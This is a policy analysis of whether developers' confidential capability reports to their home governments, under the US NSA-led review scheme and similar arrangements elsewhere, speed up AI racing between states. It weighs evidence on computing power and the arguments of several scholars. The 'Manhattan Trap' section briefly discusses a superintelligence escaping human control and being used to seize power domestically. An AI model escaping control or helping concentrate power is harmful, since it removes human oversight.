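# Whether confidential AI capability reports to home governments intensify racing between states

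## What developers report to their own governments, and the two races at stake

Confidential capability reporting is the practice by which frontier developers privately tell their home governments what their unreleased AI models can do. Frontier developers are the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable models. A developer's home government is that of the state where it has its headquarters. The United States legally required some of this reporting from late 2023 until January 2025. Since then, developers have reported under voluntary agreements, and since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has had the main role in deciding which models warrant the closest scrutiny. Analysts disagree about whether this information pushes governments to race harder against other states or gives them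 reason for caution.

A confidential capability report is any non-public information, written or not, that a developer gives its home government about what a model can do. Early access counts, because officials who can run a model can measure its abilities themselves. Private demonstrations also count. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the White House preview a model in June 2026 that it had not yet released. Warnings about something a model has discovered count too. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the US government.

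When a company releases a model, it usually publishes test results that officials in Beijing and Washington can read on the same day. A confidential report instead gives one state knowledge that its rivals lack, at least for a time, and the government partly controls how long. In the cryptography case, the companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. The government made its announcement on 2 December 2026, and the companies published theirs three days later.

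### Two races

In the firm-level race, developers compete to reach or release a capability first, sacrificing some safety to do so. For example, a company might cut a month of testing because a competitor is about to launch. In the state-level race, governments compete for superior AI through funding, export controls, espionage and military use. A state's lead, or equivalently its rival's lag, is how far the state's best AI is ahead of the rival's.

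The US government is openly racing other states in AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists May 2026 agreements for eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks, and it credits this step with making the US armed forces "the premier AI-enabled fighting force".

The two races need not speed up or slow down together. Suppose a government persuades all its developers to wait a month before each release. No domestic company loses ground to another, so each has time for extra testing. Foreign developers, who don't have to wait, gain a month, and officials who fear that may try to win it back with subsidies or tighter export controls. A single policy can also affect both races. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model, weeks after export controls had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign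 access to two of its models. Fortune (2026) explained the policy as an attempt to keep strong hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states. The request slowed a company's launch largely because of the contest with foreign governments.

### From legal duty to voluntary testing

The first American reporting channel was compulsory and began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to demand reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. President Trump rescinded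 the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Voluntary testing had begun before that and continued after it ended. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models with their developers' consent. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The original terms gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

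On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so the results can reach agencies well outside the Commerce Department. NIST says the agreements are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", so officials expect the tests to inform them about the race between states as well as about safety.

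CAISI used to publish some of its findings. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) notes that, days after the June 2026 executive order, news outlets reported that the administration had asked CAISI to stop. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) also addresses these reports. If the reports are right, the testing continues, but outsiders, including foreign governments, can no longer see the results.

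### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section sets up a classified test and a voluntary scheme for early access (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, must first develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how capable a model is in cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA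 helps write the standard and then rules on who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, officials may see a model considerably more than a month before the public does. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

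A final clause bars officials from reading the section as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. Commentators disagree about how voluntary this leaves the scheme. Breaking Defense (2026) observed that developers cannot opt out of assessment by the NSA, and that officials need tell them the outcome only "as appropriate". In a post on X that the same outlet quoted, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, said that the only optional step is handing over access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets the secret threshold. The Congressional Research Service worries instead that a major developer could decline to take part, leaving a gap in what the government knows. Both concerns can be sound, because the NSA may label a model without the company's consent,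 but without early access it would have to judge the model by whatever it could learn elsewhere.

The threshold also covers only cyber capability. The designation does not depend on a model's ability to speed up AI research, which might matter more to a state's long-run lead. CAISI's agreements cover national security capabilities generally, so they could more easily include findings about that ability.

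The agency that receives the reports is also a customer. On 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." The article also cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, to test the defences of US military networks and to gauge how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The officials who learn that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may thus be the ones with a use for it against a rival state, so learning about a capability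 could lead quickly to competing with it.

### What is public about the framework

The order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that they met the deadline, according to a White House official, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the administration went through the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish the text. The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it on behalf of 28 organisations, ranging from civil-liberties groups on the American left to free-market groups on the right. The next day, CBS News' *White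 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that it was still unpublished.

Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff would have less use of their model while the government examined it. On that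 reading, a review would slow a developer's internal work as well as its launch, which is a heavier burden than the order's text suggests.

Two of these reported details limit what officials can learn. The administration encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a government relying on this channel learns about frontier capabilities later than the developers' own researchers do. The leading Chinese developers also release many of their best models with open weights. Officials can use the framework to learn about American closed models, but to estimate the American lead they must also measure Chinese capabilities, using public releases or intelligence.

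By late summer it was unclear whether any company had used the scheme. Defense One noted that Kosiba's August remarks did not establish that it was fully operating. In September, six AI companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) covers the accord in detail.

### Britain, the European Union and China

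Britain relies on developers' consent to test frontier models, which it does through a government body, the AI Security Institute. Nolan reported that in July 2026 the institute ran cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA's British counterparts say they have access to Mythos through the institute. In April OpenAI also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on its own cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Much of what the British government learns therefore concerns American models. In practice, "confidential" often means confidential within an alliance, so more people read a report and it could leak from more places.

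The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. They must also supply technical documentation on request and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American companies. The Commission has no army or code-breaking agency, so the reports it receives are less readily used in competition between states.

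Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion. The assessment deals mostly with the content users will see and reveals little about how well a model can hack. But the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so officials can ask for more information, and outsiders would probably not hear of it.

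Submitting a model to a foreign government differs from briefing one's own. Ropes & Gray expects that a non-American developer may alarm its home government by giving its model to the NSA for classified evaluation, and that this could separate the American and foreign AI industries.

### From a report to a race

A confidential report to a government can affect the race between states only if it changes what officials believe about how dangerous a model is or how large their country's lead is, and they then act on that belief. They could fund a programme, restrict exports, impose secrecy, put the model to military use or hold it back.

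Next, a rival government has to find out. It may observe the act and try to infer what prompted it, but it can easily overestimate or underestimate the capability behind it. Or it may steal the report and learn what the officials learned. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems makes those systems a potential target. Finally, the rival has to respond, by speeding up its programme, tightening its secrecy or proposing talks.

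The cryptography findings of late 2026 show the early part of this chain. The companies reported the weaknesses, and officials took them seriously enough to call publicly for a faster move to encryption without them. From 2 December, any foreign government could read that call and infer that somebody had found something. Rivals' responses are not yet visible. Even a strong response would be an effect of reporting only if the rival would have done less without the reporting, and a government already spending on AI as fast as it can is able to do little more.

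## The case that reporting feeds the race between states

No single author makes the whole case that confidential reporting pushes states to race. Its parts come from AI forecasters, philosophers, scholars of international relations and critics of the American review scheme. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers' confidential reports increasingly reach security agencies, which judge a capability by what it would do in a conflict.
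2. Officials who judge that way find a reason to speed up in any result. Evidence of a lead shows them a prize, and evidence of a lag shows them a threat.
3. Secrecy keeps out the people who might argue for caution, such as independent scientists, most legislators and the press.
4. Secrecy also stops the government from reassuring its rival, which sees only the measures that follow a report and plans for the worst.
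5. The rival speeds up its own work, which gives the first government more reason to race and more reason to keep secrets.

Confidential reporting therefore makes the state-level race faster and more dangerous than it would otherwise be.

The argument mixes an objection to telling security agencies at all with an objection to telling them in secret. Governments could satisfy someone troubled only by the secrecy by publishing the reports, but that would not satisfy someone who thinks officials will respond to whatever they learn by racing.

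### How security officials read a capability

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a confidential briefing of this kind. The developer, OpenBrain, shows its unreleased model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, largely because only the executive branch could stop the company. Officials care most about hacking. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and the Defense Department sees a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities, and someone suggests nationalising the company. Chinese leaders then order the theft of the model, and the president retaliates with cyberattacks on China's main AI project.

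In the story, Chinese spies have been inside the company for years, so the briefing does not cause the theft. The scenario illustrates how a briefing could raise AI's military priority at home, but it gives no reason to think China would have acted differently without one.

Real officials also hear about capabilities alongside news of rivals. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of a House committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), an aide said the briefings covered recent models and their implications for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models.

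The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the June 2026 memorandum that told security agencies to use the most advanced models as part of a broader effort to keep American technological dominance over China. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security leaders and groups AI's effects under deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand and adapt to its surroundings. OpenAI chose these headings, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials think.

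*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI will eventually let the leading superpower neutralise its adversaries quickly, with little harm to itself, and then keep its position indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, holds a version of this view. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence will be "utterly decisive in international military competition". An official who believes this has reason to extend even a small lead and to fear even a small lag, since either might become permanent.

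Such beliefs can also change who controls development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government may seek more control over AI as it becomes more aware of its implications for national security. It cites a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that, once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, choices with several reasonable answers become "binary questions of national survival", and arguing for slower development then sounds like accepting defeat.

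### How secrecy keeps out critics

Officials can misread a test result, and outsiders might correct them. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. In August 2026, she argued that this oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported.

Kokotajlo had argued more broadly in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a few dozen people would judge whether the most powerful systems are trustworthy, and that only company leaders and a few executive-branch officials would read their reports. He expects the White House to hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak. He also thinks developers have a selfish reason to brief the president. If a whistleblower comes forward, a president who didn't know about the project might shut it down,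 but one who had already agreed to protect it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Governments could bring in critics without publishing anything. Mingyan Liu's memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards behind the classified tests. These centres have the expertise and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they work under Defense Department contracts, so they may be better at catching technical mistakes than at questioning whether the department should race.

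### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and all can end up less secure even if none wanted a fight. Suppose a developer tells country A that its new model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids. A buys computing power and puts the model to work in a secure facility, intending only to repair its own grid. Country B can see the purchase and the facility but not the work. Because the same model could find weak points in B's grid, B builds a similar system. A's analysts notice B's system and ask for a bigger one.

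A could tell B that its intentions are peaceful, but B has little reason to believe it, and A could prove it only by showing B which flaws the model finds. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, a term from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state must reveal enough to reassure its rival without revealing so much that it endangers itself. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI makes this especially hard because its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical. Their argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

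Two other contributors help explain why secrecy matters. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong, so a mistaken fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and miscalculate. But she argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, so her essay supports the complaint about secrecy but not the conclusion that states should slow down. Miles Brundage disagrees with her about speed, which he thinks leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

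### The Manhattan Trap

The most dangerous race would be for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that would justify a state in racing for it also imply that racing is self-defeating. Advocates of racing must believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They must also believe that states are reasonably rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that superintelligence is near.

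The first danger is war, because if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing and it would have no need to race either. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the model may turn to force.

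Racing also makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow extremely fast, because slow growth would let other states keep pace. Fast growth leaves little time to develop ways to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control.

Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enormous power at home. Whoever ran it could overcome domestic opponents as easily as foreign ones, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A racing state would have built it quickly and secretly, with little public oversight. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

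Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In the paper's illustrative payoffs for the trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9.

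On these numbers, racing would be the better choice only if trust were very low. But a confidential report could change the payoffs. If it convinced officials that winning alone was worth 8 instead of 2, holding back would make sense to them only if p were above 1/3. Secrecy could also lower each side's estimate of p, because each would see the other preparing without knowing why.

A state has a motive to race only once it understands what superintelligence could do, and a private demonstration is one way for officials to find out. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore bears on reporting, though they do not discuss developers' reports to governments. Officials could also learn the dangers from the same demonstration, and Katzke and Futerman base their hopes for cooperation on leaders recognising those dangers.

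### How racing makes opponents race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest. It begins with payoffs that reflect the case for racing. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

They cut the value of mutual racing to 1 because haste raises catastrophic risks, including loss of control, misuse of AGI and nuclear instability. They also cut the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the leader could dominate everyone else. Rivals might steal its model or sabotage its data centres before its lead grew large enough. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not.

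These payoffs do not rule out racing. If the rival races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need to claim that the rival's choice depends partly on one's own. A government that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only protection against domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that a race is inevitable can then cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather states influence their rivals through verified agreements and perhaps, with more reservations, through threats of sabotage.

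In 2025 they did not think that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. By July 2026 the United States and China were both considering blocking access to their best AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so openness had become a less reliable sign that states were not racing.

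Racing also encourages secrecy, because competitors hide research ideas that others could copy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that this secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If it also keeps competitors from reassuring each other, racing and secrecy reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is clearly racing towards superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. They add that in past rivalries, groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Confidential reporting could give developers that kind of privileged position.

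They also observe that policymakers who lack concrete evidence tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may make them less likely to start a preventive war. A classified demonstration could supply that evidence. But dismissing superintelligence also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, so keeping officials uninformed would have dangers too.

### What the case depends on

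Few of these sources discuss reporting itself. *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's essay do, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* comes close by linking what a government knows to how much control it seeks. Trahan and Liu discuss the American scheme, but their complaint is about domestic accountability. Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Rendall and colleagues, and the contributors to Kreps's collection supply only premises about how states behave.

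Kokotajlo comes closest to making the whole case, but he no longer believes an important part of it. He used to think announcing AI milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's leaders would find out what American developers had built whether or not the American public knew. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He still opposes secrecy because it makes it easier to lose control of AI or concentrate power. But if he is right about rivals, confidential reports have little effect on how fast those rivals move.

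Any claim that reporting affects the race requires that reports change what officials do, and that rivals notice and can still do more. The case that reporting feeds the race also requires that officials respond to a lead or a lag mainly by speeding up, that secrecy excludes critics who would otherwise have influenced officials, and that rivals fear more than the reports would have justified.

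## The case that reporting restrains the race or leaves it unchanged

The researchers who designed the main schemes for capability reporting wanted it to make governments safer, and they argue that officials who know what a model can do have time to repair weaknesses, need not plan against imaginary threats and can step in before a dangerous release. Sceptics think confidential reports hardly affect the race, because states can already judge where they stand from released models, benchmarks, chip counts and spying.

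### Reporting as an early warning

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose the most detailed scheme in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw often tell its maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before the public hears. They define a dual-use capability as one that could seriously threaten security or public safety, though it may also help defenders.

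The process starts with a finder, who discovers the capability. This is usually the developer, but it could be a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a coordinator, a government office that sorts the reports and passes on the important ones. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough for 100 to 1,000 reports. The coordinator sends each important report to defenders, who can act on the danger. They include the agency responsible for that kind of risk, the developer and private firms such as makers of synthetic DNA. If a threat could kill hundreds of people, it goes up to the president and the National Security Council.

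In their worked example, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws in several industries. A year later an adversary builds a similar model and attacks American infrastructure, but the attack has minimal effect.

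The plan works only if defenders have time, which requires that adversaries either not know the capability exists or have no access to a system that has it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore keep reports secret, and critics blame this secrecy for frightening rivals. Their example leaves out how the adversary might react during the year when only the United States has the model.

The government responses that O'Brien and colleagues list include giving a credible signal that a capability won't be turned into a weapon, but also gathering intelligence on foreign programmes and adding export controls. One report could therefore lead to reassurance, competition or both. Which of these follows may depend largely on who receives the report. O'Brien and colleagues considered four homes for the coordinator that would receive reports, in the Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy departments. The scheme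 that the United States adopted in 2026 gives the leading role to the NSA instead.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting more people see the evidence. Only governments would receive details of how developers train their models. Other developers and independent experts would also receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and safeguards, but developers would get it only if they contributed their own. The experts would advise officials, which partly answers the complaint that secrecy shuts out critics. Kolt and colleagues also expect mandatory reporting of test results to deter companies from rushing at the expense of safety, which would slow the race between companies.

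Kolt and colleagues see several ways for the scheme to fail. A company that must disclose its test results may test less thoroughly, so they suggest protecting companies from legal liability for the contents of their reports. Recipients may also misuse the information. Developers could limit this risk by telling only some agencies about the most dangerous capabilities. Kolt and colleagues also want recipients to be motivated to act impartially, but an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign networks would struggle to meet that standard.

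### Knowing instead of guessing

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the broader case for informing officials. It argues that defences take time to build and that new capabilities spread quickly. Once a frontier model can do something, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models can usually do it soon. Testing an unreleased American model therefore shows officials what many other people will soon have, and they can strengthen infrastructure or expand biological defences in the meantime. Waiting until release can be too late, because nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has published them.

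Egan and colleagues also warn against basing policy solely on "speculative fears". IFP, another think tank, made a similar point in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to help build the means for pacing. Pacing means deliberately holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. IFP warned that if serious risks appeared before officials had prepared, public pressure could produce badly designed or even draconian measures, and cited a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

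A government that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals may plan for the worst, as Americans did during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Suppose officials score hacking ability out of 100. They think their rival's best model scores between 40 and 70 and their own country's scores between 50 and 80, so in the worst case they are 20 points behind. If a developer then accurately reports that its model scores 65, the worst case shrinks to a lag of 5 points. Even a disappointing score of 52 would shrink it to 18, because the officials had already assumed 50. An accurate report about its own side should therefore never make a government that plans for the worst more afraid of being behind.

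This reassurance can fail in two ways. Officials who learn of a sudden jump at home may decide the rival could have made the same jump. If the report of 65 leads them to raise the top of the rival's range to 90, the worst case becomes a lag of 25 points, which is worse than before. Officials may also plan around the average instead of the worst case. The midpoints of the original ranges put their country 10 points ahead, and a report of 52 would put it 3 points behind, so the same disappointing score would give them a reason to speed up.

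Voluntary reporting may also leave officials unsure what AI systems can do. Egan and colleagues describe a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of legal and regulatory risks. They add that a company that discloses a problem can look more dangerous than competitors that don't disclose the same problem.

None of these supporters wants the United States to stop competing. Egan and colleagues say better information would help officials choose military and intelligence investments that preserve America's advantage. IFP recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, partly to gain time for managing risks, and also wants talks with China on safety guidelines. They argue that informed governments make fewer dangerous mistakes, which can be true even in an intense race.

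### What states can see without reports

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that confidential reports change much. One reason is Kokotajlo's later view that rivals race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. Another is that much of the information is already public.

Using an index that combines many test results into a single measure of model capability, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the American lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months. These figures measure different things, since not every open-weight model is Chinese. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open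 and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that correction also applied to Epoch AI's figure, four months would become nearly eight, which is within Wang's range.

Outsiders can estimate computing power as well. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that the buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to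 141,000.

That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The interval is wide, but even its upper end would be about 12%. Officials don't need a confidential report to learn that America's largest site is far bigger than this one.

But the comparison covers one site in each country, and national totals are harder to estimate. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing power, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Parrack argues that this advantage makes pacing feasible for the United States, so public estimates can support restraint without secret ones.

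Some computing power doesn't show up in pictures of Chinese data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese users will rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s from foreign cloud services this year. That is roughly 12 times the Huawei site's capacity. Hidden purchases can also make estimates inaccurate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while even the highest estimates of smuggling typically involved tens of thousands of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

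These gaps weaken the claim that public evidence is enough, but they don't show that confidential capability reports are useful. A government can learn little about how many chips China has from an American developer's account of its own model. Spies, customs officers and cloud companies are better placed to find out.

### What unreleased models add

Public benchmarks measure only models that outsiders can use. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies' internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, public benchmarks would fall further and further behind the frontier, and a government with inside knowledge would have a real advantage over one without it.

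Some of the hidden progress still becomes public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Any government could conclude from the proof that Anthropic had a better model than those it had released. But a proof is poor evidence of how well the same model can break into a power company's network, and companies choose when to announce their successes.

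Reports can fill this gap only if they cover internal models, which the American framework may miss because it reportedly favors models close to release. Reports also cover only one side. Suppose America's released models are six months ahead of China's, and a developer tells American officials about an internal model four months ahead of its own released one. The officials might conclude that the lead is ten months. If Chinese developers also have internal models, three months ahead of their released ones, the real lead is seven months, which is closer to the six months officials would have estimated without the report.

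The sceptics' argument is therefore strong on computing power and the rough order of the competitors, but weaker on what the best models can do, especially in hacking. That part of their argument will weaken further if companies release less.

### If governments mainly want an advantage

If governments turned out to use reports mostly to get ahead, for example by using a new hacking model against a rival before the model's release, supporters of reporting would have to concede that informing officials does not by itself make them more careful, and that it matters greatly which officials learn first. They could still argue that a government seeking an advantage has every reason to protect its own power grid. But a country that can attack others is more frightening to its rivals when it becomes harder to attack, and supporters would have to count that fear against reporting.

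Sceptics would have to give up the claim that reports contain little new, since officials can't gain an edge from something everybody knows. They could reply that the government would have had the same model after its release, so the report gave it only a few extra weeks or months. In hacking, that time could be valuable, because a software flaw is useful to an attacker until somebody patches it. A head start that short would matter much less in a long contest over chips and research. If Kokotajlo is right about rivals, reports might affect who is ahead without making anyone race harder.

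### Where supporters, sceptics and critics disagree

1. Whether a state takes more risks or fewer when it knows where it stands. Sceptics doubt that reports improve this knowledge much.
2. What officials do when they learn that their country is ahead. Supporters hope they will use the lead to make AI safer, and critics expect them to try to extend it.
3. What officials do when they learn that their country is behind. Critics expect crash programmes, while supporters think that guesswork causes worse panics than bad news does.
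4. Whether developers give officials an honest picture or use briefings to win favourable policies.
5. Whether secrecy mostly gives defenders time or mostly lets the state keep a discovery for its own use.
6. Whether reports lead to export controls that governments would not have imposed on public evidence alone.
7. Whether governments use what they learn to slow racing among their own developers. A critic could accept that they do and still think that reporting makes the state-level race worse.
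8. Whether rivals find out what developers have reported, and whether they could race any harder if they did. Sceptics have the most at stake here.
9. Whether reports help states reach agreements, by showing officials what they need to control, or get in the way because neither side can safely show the other what it knows.

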